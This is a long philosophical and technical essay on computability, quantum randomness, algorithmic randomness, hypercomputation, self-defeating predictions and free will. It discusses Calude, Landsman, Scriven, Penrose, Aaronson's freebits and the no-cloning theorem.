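Superdeterminism may threaten freedom more than ordinary determinism does. Some philosophers hold that Alice's choice is free if she would have acted differently had she wanted to, even if the past determined what she wanted. In an ordinary deterministic world, had she wanted to measure the same photons at another angle, she would have done so. Waegell and McQueen point out that the laws of some superdeterministic theories forbid this, so by this standard she is not free to measure those photons at another angle. The restriction is narrow, because it concerns only which photons she can measure at which angle.

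## Whether finite data could show that nature is uncomputable

Bell tests can refute local hidden variables because such theories limit S to 2, and a finite set of measurements can clearly exceed that limit. No finite record can rule out a computable universe in this way, because a program can print any finite record by storing it as a list. The 245 results from Delft are computable in this sense, and a trillion results would be too, whatever process produced them.

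Only an infinite sequence can be uncomputable, and changing finitely many of its digits doesn't affect whether it is computable. An uncomputable sequence can begin with a billion 0s, as Calude, Meyerstein and Salomaa (2012) point out in *The Universe is lawless or “Pantôn chrêmatôn metron anthrôpon einai”*. A computable sequence can also look random. Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, give the example 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, which lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length. In the long run, each block of digits appears in this sequence as often as it would in tosses of a fair coin. Agüero Trejo and colleagues conclude that no statistical test can decide whether a source is computable.

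Physicists accept many laws that cover infinitely many cases after checking only finitely many. Finite data might therefore make it reasonable to believe that nature is uncomputable, even if the data could never prove it.

### Random bits

A quantum random number generator measures particles and records each result as a 0 or a 1. Suppose it runs forever, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, as quantum theory predicts for such a device. The programs that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability that the generator's first 11 bits match the output of program 1 is 1/2<sup>11</sup>, that its first 12 bits match the output of program 2 is 1/2<sup>12</sup>, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2<sup>10</sup>, so the chance that the generator matches any program forever is less than one in a thousand. Starting with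 21 bits instead of 11 lowers this to less than one in a million. Since one can start with any number of bits, the chance of matching any program forever is zero.

Yet such random bits do not let a machine compute any function it could not compute without them, as de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956). Suppose a machine that uses random bits answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program can simulate it on every possible sequence of one coin toss, then two, then three, and so on. For each length, the program adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each answer. It prints the first answer whose total exceeds one half, which must be right because the wrong answer has probability at most 1/3.

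The theorem also covers a machine with only a tiny chance of getting every answer in an infinite list right. Some run of coin tosses must raise that chance above 2/3, and an ordinary program can have that run built in.

The odds themselves must be computable. If a coin's probability of heads were an uncomputable number whose digits encoded which programs halt, a machine could solve the halting problem by tossing the coin to estimate that number, though estimating it to within about a millionth would take some 250 billion tosses. A photon's odds of passing through a polariser set at a random angle are probably uncomputable too, but their digits would be random and wouldn't encode which programs halt.

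### Attempts to certify uncomputable bits

A fair coin could land heads forever, which would be a computable sequence, although the probability of this is zero. In *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* (2008), Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil claimed more than zero probability for certain quantum measurements: that they can never produce a computable infinite sequence. Agüero Trejo and colleagues give a recent version of the argument.

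1. Prepare a system with at least three possible results, and measure something whose result quantum theory does not predict with certainty.
2. By a version of the Kochen-Specker theorem, which is also behind the 33 directions in the free will theorem, the result does not exist before the measurement. This assumes that a result that already existed would not depend on what else the experimenter measures alongside it.
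3. If endless repetition gave a computable sequence, the results would have existed beforehand.
4. The sequence is therefore uncomputable.

They also conclude that no program can correctly predict infinitely many of the digits, which is a stronger claim than uncomputability. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (2010) illustrates the difference by inserting a 0 after every digit of an uncomputable sequence. The new sequence is still uncomputable, but half of its digits are easy to predict.

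The third step assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. A measurement that creates its own result could by chance create a 0 every time, and an infinite sequence of 0s is computable. Bohmians also reject the second step, because in their theory a result can depend on the whole experimental arrangement. Calude, Meyerstein and Salomaa acknowledge that the conclusion requires excluding such theories and the many-worlds interpretation.

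Agüero Trejo and colleagues built a random number generator from a superconducting circuit with three energy levels, and report that their experiment shows that its output is uncomputable. They used its bits to test whether numbers are prime. A standard test of a number n tries some of the numbers smaller than n. If n is not prime, at least half of the smaller numbers reveal this. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the test never fails if it takes the smaller numbers from a long enough string that no much shorter program can print.

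The team counted failures in ten strings of about 4.3 billion bits from each source. For n = 9, the quantum device averaged 536 failures, compared with 266 and 260 for two ordinary programs. The team argues that better randomness gives a wider variety of numbers to try, and so more chances of a rare failure.

A simpler explanation is that the device was slightly biased. The test fails to detect that 9 is not prime only when it uses 1 or 8, which correspond to the blocks 000 and 111. A source that favours one digit produces these blocks more often, and a split of 57% to 43% would double the failures. The device misread its three levels between 5% and 22% of the time, so such a bias is possible. Earlier tests of other quantum generators found no clear advantage. Even a real difference from the two programs tested would not show that the device differs from every program.

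### Algorithmic randomness and determinism

A string is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. A string of a million 0s is not random, because a one-line program prints it. Most strings are random, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. An endless sequence is algorithmically random if there is a fixed number c such that, for every n, any program that prints the first n digits is at least n − c bits long. Fair coin tosses produce such a sequence with probability one.

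Landsman (2020), in *Indeterminism and Undecidability*, uses this definition to argue that no deterministic theory can reproduce quantum mechanics. Bell's theorem, by contrast, allows deterministic theories that give up locality or measurement independence. Landsman explains the difference by saying that Bell required a theory to match only the probabilities of single results, not the properties of whole sequences. In a hidden-variable theory of an endless series of measurements with even odds, a function h gives the hidden variables in each run, and a function g turns them into a result, so the nth result is g(h(n)).

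If the theory supplies both functions, it describes the entire sequence. Chaitin proved that a formal system can determine only finitely many digits of an algorithmically random sequence. This sequence is therefore not algorithmically random, and the theory contradicts quantum mechanics. If the theory does not supply h, the hidden variables have to come from a random source outside the theory. Landsman calls this source a random oracle and concludes that a theory that relies on one is not really deterministic.

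Landsman admits that this is a stronger notion of determinism than usual. The doubling map is deterministic in the usual sense, but its readings are algorithmically random if the binary digits of its starting value are. In *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (2022), Landsman replies that random initial conditions cannot explain random results, because the universe has only one initial state, which fixes everything after it.

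However, a single fixed state can be algorithmically random. *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) adds a law to Bohmian mechanics that requires the particles' initial positions to be algorithmically random relative to |ψ|². In a simple example, each particle in a series starts in the top half of its wave if the corresponding digit of a random sequence is 1, and in the bottom half if it is 0. Measuring the spins deflects each particle up or down accordingly, so the results reproduce the sequence.

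They prove that the results are algorithmically random, in a suitable technical sense, for any series of measurements that a program can specify. The restriction to such series is necessary because someone who knew all the positions could choose a direction for each particle that made every result "up". A deterministic theory can therefore produce results as random as those of quantum mechanics if its initial state is uncomputable. Landsman's argument seems to establish no more than this.

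The argument also works only if the future is infinite. Şahin (2021), in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, points out that if time is finite, some program prints every result anyone will ever obtain. Şahin adds that an unknowable algorithm could generate even an algorithmically random infinite sequence. This is wrong as stated, because no program, known or unknown, prints such a sequence. But a sequence could look random to everyone and still come from a program that nobody can find.

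Landsman has a separate argument for finite records, but concedes that data could hardly disprove deterministic theories. Because of Chaitin's theorem about shortest programs, nobody could prove that a long series of results is algorithmically random. The argument also fails if the quantum probabilities are only approximately correct, as Landsman expects.

### A box that solves the halting problem

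In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might one day bring a device that computes an uncomputable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) considers how people could test such a device. Suppose the device is a sealed box. A user enters a program, and the box displays "stops" or "never stops".

Running a program can show that it stops, but never that it will run forever. The user can therefore confirm a correct answer of "stops" and catch a wrong answer of "never stops", though either may take longer than the age of the universe. However long the program runs, the user can't catch a wrong "stops" or confirm a correct "never stops".

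A proof can sometimes show whether the box's answer is right. Suppose someone had asked the box in 1990 whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would ever stop. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, would have shown whether the answer was right. But no proof system can identify every program that never stops.

Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the box on programs whose behaviour people have already worked out. One wrong answer would refute the claim that it solves the halting problem, but a perfect score would not prove it, because the box might contain a table of answers or a very good theorem-proving program. It would be more impressive if the box answered equally fast however difficult the proof was, though a table could do that too.

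People can sometimes check answers that they could not calculate. Suppose the owner of a box claims that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. A tester secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and uses the box to identify which one it was. If the networks differed only in their labels, the box would be right half the time by chance, and its probability of passing 20 rounds would be less than one in a million. Similar methods work for much harder problems, but not for the halting problem, because for any finite test, a long enough ordinary computation could find answers that satisfy the tester.

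The visitors might instead bring a sheet of paper with the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's number, the probability that a program stops if coin tosses determine its digits. This number is

Ω = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>,

where the sum covers every program p that stops, and |p| is its length in bits. Each program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another.

The sheet would settle the halting problem for every program of up to 1,000 bits. A user could run all programs in parallel and, whenever a program p of |p| bits stopped, add 2<sup>−|p|</sup> to a total, until the total reached the number on the sheet. Any program of up to 1,000 bits still running at that point would never stop, because stopping would add at least 2<sup>−1000</sup> and make the total too large to match the digits. Leitsch and colleagues cite a 7,780-bit program for the Riemann hypothesis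 on one universal computer, so 7,780 digits would be enough to settle it.

The same procedure can partly check the digits on the sheet. If the total rises too high for them, they are wrong. If the digits give too large a number, the total never reaches it, but the user cannot distinguish this from slow progress. Statistical tests would not help, because Ω is algorithmically random and its digits look like coin tosses.

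### Solomonoff induction

How confident should someone become as the box or the sheet passes more tests? Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is a general method for predicting observations. It considers every program that could have printed the observations so far and gives a program of length |p| the weight 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, so simpler hypotheses count for more. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next digit is 1 is

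M(x1)/M(x),

where x1 is x followed by a 1. (M needs a slight correction, because some programs print x and then nothing more.) No program can carry out this method exactly, because it would have to know what every program eventually prints.

Every hypothesis is a program, so the list leaves out the hypothesis that a box solves the halting problem. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai objects that the method gives such a box probability zero, whereas a reasonable person would give it a small chance. No number of correct answers from the box can raise that probability. Adding halting boxes to the list would still leave out some more powerful device. Dai argues that every formal method of induction has a gap of this kind.

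Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that it still predicts well. If a k-bit program can compute a rival method's probabilities, Solomonoff induction gives the actual observations at least about 2<sup>−k</sup> times the probability that the rival gives them. If k is 1,000, its total disadvantage is at most about that of having to guess 1,000 coin tosses correctly, no matter how many predictions it makes. This holds even if the observations come from an uncomputable source.

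People who had the sheet and had independently verified its first 40 digits would expect the 41st to match as well. Solomonoff induction would soon predict this too if the sheet were among its observations, because a short program can copy the verified digits from the sheet without calculating Ω.

This answers the worry about prediction, at least if human reasoning is computable, which Penrose denies, but it leaves Dai's complaint about belief unanswered. Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities only to observations, so it cannot express growing confidence that the sheet is also right about digits nobody will ever check. People can reasonably have such confidence, especially if they understand how the visitors obtained the digits.

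### Support from a well-tested theory

A theory can be testable even if no program can work out all its predictions. Suppose a theory predicts that when an instrument's dial is set to n, the instrument displays the number of steps program n takes before it stops, or 0 if the program never stops. No program can calculate all these readings, but a tester with a computer would eventually detect any wrong one. She can check a positive number by running the program for that many steps, and she would discover a wrong 0 when the program stops. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The computable testability of theories making uncomputable predictions*, worked out how uncomputable a theory's predictions can be while computable methods can still test it.

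If the instrument passed thousands of tests, and the theory explained how it worked and correctly predicted unrelated phenomena, it would be reasonable to believe the readings that nobody can confirm. A sceptic could still match the data with a computable table of all the readings so far, but the table would not predict the next one.

No known theory has this kind of support. General relativity has passed many tests, but none covers the region inside a rotating black hole where the proposed computer would deliver its answer. Quantum mechanics has the best evidence, but only for uncomputable random bits. If its probabilities are exact and measurement results are independent, an infinite sequence of those results is uncomputable with probability one.

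Relativity may strengthen this case. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) summarises an argument by Ulvi Yurtsever that if measurement results were only pseudo-random, the patterns in a long enough series would allow faster-than-light signals. But people could send such signals only if they could find the patterns, so the argument does not rule out that the results come from a program too complicated for anyone to discover.

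The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has proposed a deterministic theory in which quantum mechanics arises from something like the Game of Life. If the rule and initial state of such a universe were computable, a program could produce the output of every quantum random number generator in it. If a theory of this kind correctly predicted something that quantum mechanics gets wrong, the same indirect reasoning would favour a computable universe.

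## Predictions that are told to the person predicted

Even in a universe that was deterministic and computable, as 't Hooft's might be, some predictions would fail because their subject heard them. Suppose a psychologist tells Anna whether she will accept a job, and Anna has resolved to do the opposite of whatever the psychologist says. Either prediction will be wrong, however much the psychologist knows about her.

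Let the prediction be P and Anna's decision be A, each equal to 1 if she accepts and 0 if she declines. Anna has resolved to do the opposite of what is predicted, so A = 1 − P, but the prediction is correct only if A = P. Both equations hold only if P = 1 − P, which gives P = 1/2, but P must be 0 or 1.

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) calls people with Anna's motive "contrapredictive". A very simple machine can also falsify the predictions it is given. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given the prediction "red". Newton's laws allow such a box, and a hobbyist could build one, so the proof needs neither free will nor quantum mechanics. Even Laplace's demon would fail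 to predict which light flashes if it had to feed its prediction to the box.

A box that flashes green when told "red" and red when told "green" is compatible with determinism. Suppose a computer has to tell the box its prediction, and its program prints "red" whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. The box then flashes green. The initial state and the laws fix both events, and an onlooker who tells the box nothing can forecast both. The computer can even store the correct forecast, "I will print red and the box will flash green", in its own memory, but it still cannot give the box a correct prediction.

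Defiance is only one of four possible responses to a yes-or-no prediction. Anna might accept regardless of the prediction, decline regardless, do what the psychologist predicts, or do the opposite. The psychologist can announce a correct prediction in the first three cases, and in the third, either prediction would be correct. Real people may switch between these responses, for instance by defying a prediction only when they suspect manipulation.

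Anna also cannot prove both psychologists wrong if they announce opposite predictions. Scriven notes that a person with n options can prove at most n − 1 different predictions wrong.

### Sealed predictions

The psychologist can avoid the problem by keeping the prediction from Anna until she has acted. Aaronson (2013) suggests a sealed envelope or its cryptographic equivalent. In the cryptographic version, the psychologist adds a long random string to the prediction, scrambles the result with a standard one-way function and publishes the output. Anna can't work out the prediction from the output, and the psychologist can't change the prediction afterwards without her noticing.

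Scriven thought that secrecy might not be enough. If Anna knows all the psychologist's data and can calculate quickly, she can work out the prediction and then do the opposite. Scriven concluded that the data cannot imply a correct prediction of her choice. The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that his argument assumes that both Anna and the psychologist have time to finish calculating. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so there may be no pair of time limits that lets both finish. If the psychologist has complete data and the world is deterministic, the data do imply what Anna will do, but at least one of the two will fail to work it out in time.

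*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) turns Scriven's idea into an explicit construction. For any deterministic prediction program with a fixed time limit, the paper shows how to build an experiment that runs the program on a description of the experiment itself. The experiment then sets the first digit of its result to the opposite of the first digit forecast. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such an experiment can contain its own description. The experiment generates the forecast itself, so nobody has to announce it.

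The construction defeats each program with a separate experiment, and a second program with a longer time limit can run that whole experiment and get the result right. People could defeat sealed predictions by this method only if they could reproduce the predictor's entire calculation before acting. Anna could not do this if the prediction came from a scan of her brain and a month of work in a data centre. She could still decide by tossing a fair coin, and if nobody could predict the toss, a sealed prediction would be right half the time.

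### Announced probabilities

The psychologist might instead announce a probability. Suppose that when Anna hears she will accept with probability p, she accepts with probability 1 − p. If the psychologist says 70%, Anna puts 30 black balls and 70 white ones in a bag, and accepts if she draws a black one. The only correct announcement is 50%, which was not an option when the prediction had to be yes or no, and which does not indicate whether she will accept.

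Suppose her response changes abruptly at 50%. She is certain to accept if told that her probability of accepting is below 50%, and certain to decline if told it is 50% or more. No announcement is then correct, because her actual probability of accepting is 100% after she hears any figure below 50% and 0% after she hears any other.

Two papers of 1954, one by the economist Herbert Simon and the other Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, used this idea to show that social scientists can sometimes publish correct forecasts even though people react to them. Let R(P) be the result that follows if a forecaster announces P. A correct announcement is a fixed point, a value P* for which

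R(P*) = P*.

Suppose the forecast P is a share between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. R(P) must also lie between 0 and 1, so R(P) − P is at least zero when P is 0 and at most zero when P is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, R(P) − P must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

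Simon applied this to election polls. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the published poll showed an even race, but each extra point in the poll lowers her share of the vote by 0.4 points because some voters like to support the underdog. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 56%, and if the pollster publishes 56%, she will get 57.6%, so both predictions will be wrong. But if the pollster publishes 57.1%, she will get almost exactly that.

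Critics have objected that votes come in whole numbers, so the response can't be continuous. This hardly matters in a large electorate. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast is correct to within one vote. But the argument gives no useful guarantee for an electorate of one, which is like Anna's case, because a forecast that is off by one vote can then be completely wrong.

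Scriven claimed that contrapredictive people can defy announced statistics too. If someone predicts that Anna will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, she can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But under this rule, a forecast of 50% comes true. To defy that forecast as well, she has to choose some other frequency, and then her response must jump somewhere as the forecast varies from 0% to 100%.

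Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a typical commodity, where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the published forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters have to know how the price would respond to any forecast they might publish, including how far suppliers would believe it. A correct forecast can therefore exist without anyone being able to find it.

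In Palacio-Vera's own model, "trackers" do what they expect most others to do and "hermits" do the opposite. Customers in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid roads they expect to be busy are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true because people act on it, even when no correct private forecast is possible. When a significant share of people are hermits, people who adjust their expectations after each mistake settle into a stable pattern. Anyone who can forecast this pattern privately can also forecast it publicly, without knowing how many people will believe the forecast.

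These results depend on the details of the model. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) considers a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Popper's inference to indeterminism

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict itself, even under classical physics. To predict its own future, a machine needs a complete description of its present state. But recording the description changes that state, and so does every later step of the calculation. Popper also used Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine cannot always predict whether it will be able to answer certain questions about its own consistency. This second argument is weaker, because a machine that responds to all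 such questions with an error message is easy to predict.

Popper concluded that the universe is indeterministic. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, defends this inference and explains that Popper was arguing against "scientific determinism", the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate every event in advance. The contrapredictive box refutes determinism in that sense, but not in the usual sense. A large enough pattern in the Game of Life could contain both a predictor and a contrapredictive device. The predictor would fail, even though the rules would fix every cell at every step.

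The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general result about predictors in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*. He showed that even a finite, classical universe without chaos cannot contain two infallible scientists. Suppose one scientist has to say whether the other will answer yes, and the other has to say whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right, however powerful their computers are. The result holds even if their input already contains the correct answer, and would still hold if signals could travel infinitely fast.

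Ismael gives a physical reason why determinism does not guarantee an infallible predictor. In special relativity, what happens in a room ten seconds from now can depend on events happening now up to three million kilometres away, and signals from most of those events have not yet reached the room. In Newtonian physics, influences can travel at any speed, so a predictor would have to know that it had accounted for everything in the universe. Under either theory, no one inside the universe could collect enough data to be certain of a future event.

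This shows that nobody could have the demon's knowledge, but it hardly explains the failure with the box. A predictor can know everything relevant about the box and still fail, without any distant event interfering. Ismael's second point explains this better. Every causal chain from the predictor's data to the flash passes through the announcement, and the box is built to do the opposite of what is announced. The same problem often affects election forecasters and stock-market analysts, but not astronomers, whose forecasts have almost no effect on the planets.

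Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* finds the earlier solutions inadequate and argues that the paradox supports the Humean view of laws, on which the laws of nature only summarise what happens and do not make it happen. That would help to explain why a perfect predictor and a working contrapredictive device can never meet. But it is not clear that this needs an explanation from physics. Nobody can tell you correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing this will make you skip them, because you would have to both eat the eggs and skip them. Whenever a real predictor meets a real device, either the prediction is wrong or the device breaks down. Ordinary laws allow both outcomes, whether they summarise events or make them happen.

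### MacKay on predictions a person need not accept

In 1960 the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay used a related argument to defend free will in a deterministic world. Suppose a scientist can describe Anna's brain completely and calculate her decision from the description. Her beliefs are part of the state of her brain, so believing the description would change her brain and make the description out of date. The scientist could instead write a description that would be accurate if she believed it. But that description would be inaccurate if she did not believe it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it.

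An astronomer's eclipse forecast is different, because anyone who accepts the astronomer's data and theory has to accept the forecast too. MacKay concluded that Anna's choice is logically indeterminate for her until she makes it, even if silent onlookers can predict it with certainty.

His argument works best for complete descriptions of a brain. Many predictions about actions would be correct whether or not the person predicted believed them. If Anna loves the job and would accept it either way, the prediction that she will accept is true, and she would be wrong to disbelieve it.

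The argument also seems not to address what worries people about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that people are alarmed by the thought that the distant past and the laws of nature control them like marionettes, whether or not anyone can predict the movements. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael 2016) defends a narrower freedom, the ability to adopt a policy of acting against announced predictions and to carry it out. This freedom is compatible with determinism, but the box with two lights can also do the opposite of what is predicted, so this ability can be only a small part of what people mean by free will.

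### Whether a prediction can be faster than the decision

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that people feel free because they usually cannot know a decision until they have made it. He begins with the halting problem, which implies that no program can determine in general whether a decision-maker will ever reach a decision. He admits that this may not matter in practice, because real decisions have deadlines. He then considers decision-makers with a time limit of T steps, counting a failure to answer in time as a no, and adapts a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

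1. Suppose one general method could always tell, within T steps, what any such decision-maker will decide on any problem.
2. Someone could then build a decision-maker that applies the method to itself and does the opposite. Reversing the answer takes almost no extra time, so it also decides within the limit.
3. The method is wrong about this decision-maker, so no such method exists.

Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decision itself. This result is sound, but it doesn't support Lloyd's stronger claims that nobody can take a shortcut and that predicting our decisions takes on average at least as much effort as making them. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" takes a billion steps, but anyone who reads it can predict the output at once. Similarly, Anna may agonise for a week over whether to take a job when her friends knew from the start that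 she would.

The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a calculation, not the seconds they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and tells the brain's owner what she will decide before she has decided. The proof allows this, because the computer could take more steps than the brain and still finish sooner. Anna does not have this speed advantage when she uses her own brain to simulate her decision. That may be part of why her choices seem open to her, though a theorem about programs cannot show what causes a feeling.

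### Penrose's argument from self-prediction

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose uses the same kind of defiance to draw a conclusion about physics. He considers "strong determinism", the view that a precise mathematical scheme fixes the entire history of the universe. If the scheme were computable, he argues, a person could in principle calculate what she was going to do and then decide to do something else, which would be a contradiction. He infers that the scheme is probably uncomputable, unless many-worlds is true. He is "somewhat uneasy" about this way of avoiding the contradiction and expects the true rules to be more subtle.

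Calude and colleagues reply that the person could not finish the calculation in time. Suppose a universal computer could predict the result of every calculation faster than the calculation itself. For any result, one of the computer's programs is at least as fast as all the others, and its running time is the shortest in which the computer can produce that result. To predict the result of this program, the same computer would have to produce it in even less time, which is impossible. Every universal predictor is therefore too slow for some tasks, and Calude and colleagues say these include predicting some of its own actions.

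Their proof shows that no computer can outrun every calculation. It does not directly show that Anna can't outrun the calculation Penrose has in mind, but a simpler argument does. Suppose that Anna is computable and has to decide by noon. She plans to calculate what she will do and then do the opposite, or decline if she has no answer by then. Her calculation must either give a wrong answer or fail to finish by noon, because she will do the opposite of any answer she gets in time.

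An accurate step-by-step simulation would never finish, because the simulated Anna would be running her own simulation, which would contain another, and so on. The simulation could therefore never get ahead of the real Anna. She might take a shortcut and conclude that she will decline because the simulation will not finish, but that conclusion is false if she then accepts out of defiance. An outsider with a faster computer could correctly calculate what she will do, as long as the outsider does not tell her the result.

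Penrose's contradiction therefore never arises. Even if some program can reproduce the whole universe, a person inside it may not be able to run the program on herself and get the answer before she acts.

Suppose that the laws were uncomputable and Anna were an oracle machine with a device that could answer every question needed to apply them. She still could not correctly calculate her own decision and then do the opposite, for the same reason. Uncomputability is therefore not what rules out the contradiction. If the threat of contradiction were a good argument against computable laws, it would also be a good argument against laws that an oracle machine could follow.

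Calude and colleagues reject Penrose's argument but support his conclusion on other grounds. They cite theorems that no program can decide, for every formula in a large class, whether its integral over an infinite range is finite, and they find examples of such problems in elementary physics. These problems, like the question of whether a billiard ball will ever return to its starting point, count against the super-bold thesis, but they do not show that any physical process is impossible to simulate.

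Calude and colleagues also report Gödel's opinion, which they take from notes by the mathematician Rudy Rucker. Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to refute it. He concluded that the theory exists but that no mischievous person will ever learn it. He compared this with time travel, which he considered possible although no traveller would ever manage to kill his past self.

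Gödel saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because people do not deliberately do the opposite of what they want. Someone who intends to have tea and predicts that she will is usually right, partly because of that intention. Ismael describes an extreme case, a machine that must predict the answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays is correct, so it needs no evidence and can choose freely.

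## Whether quantum mechanics prevents copying and predicting a brain

A sealed envelope stops Anna from defying the psychologist's prediction, but the psychologist still has to know enough about her brain to make the prediction. Quantum mechanics may limit this knowledge, because measuring a quantum state usually changes it and no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Scott Aaronson has proposed that some human choices might therefore be impossible to predict even statistically, although the laws of physics are computable. Experiments suggest that noise makes a brain's exact activity unpredictable. Aaronson's proposal requires that this noise lack ordinary probabilities, and the experiments give no sign that it does.

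### From Eddington to Turing's broadcast

In a 1932 lecture, the physicist Niels Bohr said that anyone who tried to find out what every atom in an animal was doing would kill the animal. He suggested that living things have just enough freedom from examination to hide their ultimate secrets. The physicist Arthur Compton later wrote that known physical conditions fix only a range of possible events, and that a person who chooses adds a factor these conditions do not supply. Aaronson (2013) quotes both men as forerunners in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. Compton went beyond Bohr's point about what an investigator can learn and made a claim about what causes a choice, but he conceded that an outside observer would see only physical law at work.

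Turing addressed the question in a BBC talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He argued that a digital computer can imitate any calculating machine, so if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. The argument assumes that a brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing acknowledged that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied this, arguing that the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible even in theory. Turing neither endorsed the objection nor answered it directly.

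Later in the talk, however, he suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He thought neither was necessary, because a fully determined machine can look random to anyone who does not know how it works. A computer with a supply of radium could behave like a typical person without being able to predict what any particular person will do. Eddington's objection therefore counts against predicting Anna, but not against building a machine that talks and acts much as she does.

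### The no-cloning theorem

In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no machine can copy every quantum state. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩ or any superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine could copy each of these onto a blank quantum bit that starts as |0⟩. It would leave |0⟩|0⟩ as it is and turn |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Schrödinger's equation is linear, which means that the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately. Given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it would therefore produce

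(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

But two copies of the original state would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2 = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

These states are different, so the machine cannot exist. When someone measures whether each of the two quantum bits is 0 or 1, the results always match in the first state but differ half the time in the second.

Measuring a quantum bit doesn't get around the theorem, because the measurement yields a single 0 or 1, which gives little information about α and β, and destroys the original state. Imperfect copying is possible, but the best possible machine for copying an unknown quantum bit makes two copies that each pass a comparison with the original only five times in six. If the machine copies 100 separate quantum bits, the chance that one copy of each will all pass is about one in 80 million.

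Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state to another place, but only by destroying the original. If Anna's identity depended on unknown quantum states, a machine could send her to Mars, but it could not also leave her on Earth. Aaronson points out that this would remove an old puzzle about copying people.

The no-cloning theorem affects the prediction of decisions only if unknown quantum states affect decisions. It allows a machine to copy |0⟩ and |1⟩, which is enough to copy a book, and to prepare more copies of any known state. If Anna's decisions depend only on which of her neurons are connected and how strongly, a scanner could copy everything relevant without recording the state of any electron.

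Even then, a predictor might still be able to give probabilities. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but half of any large sample decays in about 1,600 years. If the quantum events in Anna's brain were like this, the psychologist could still correctly say that she has a 70% chance of accepting the job.

### Aaronson's freebits

Aaronson's proposal is meant to rule out even this kind of forecast. It relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risks with known odds, such as those of a roulette wheel, and uncertainty whose probabilities nobody can reliably estimate, such as whether a wholly new kind of business will succeed. The second kind is now called Knightian uncertainty. Radioactive decay belongs to the first kind, because its odds are known very precisely.

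Aaronson's argument starts from the fact that quantum mechanics gives the probability of every measurement result once the state is known, but does not specify the universe's initial state.

1. Some quantum states date from the early universe, and nothing has measured them since. No record on an everyday scale, anywhere in their past, fixes what they are.
2. Nobody can discover such a state without disturbing it, because of the no-cloning theorem.
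3. No known law assigns probabilities to the possible initial states, so the uncertainty about these states is Knightian. Aaronson calls a quantum bit of this kind a freebit.
4. The brain amplifies some freebits. One might affect whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opens, which affects whether the neuron fires, which eventually affects a choice.
5. Some choices are therefore unpredictable even statistically, however good the predictor's technology is.

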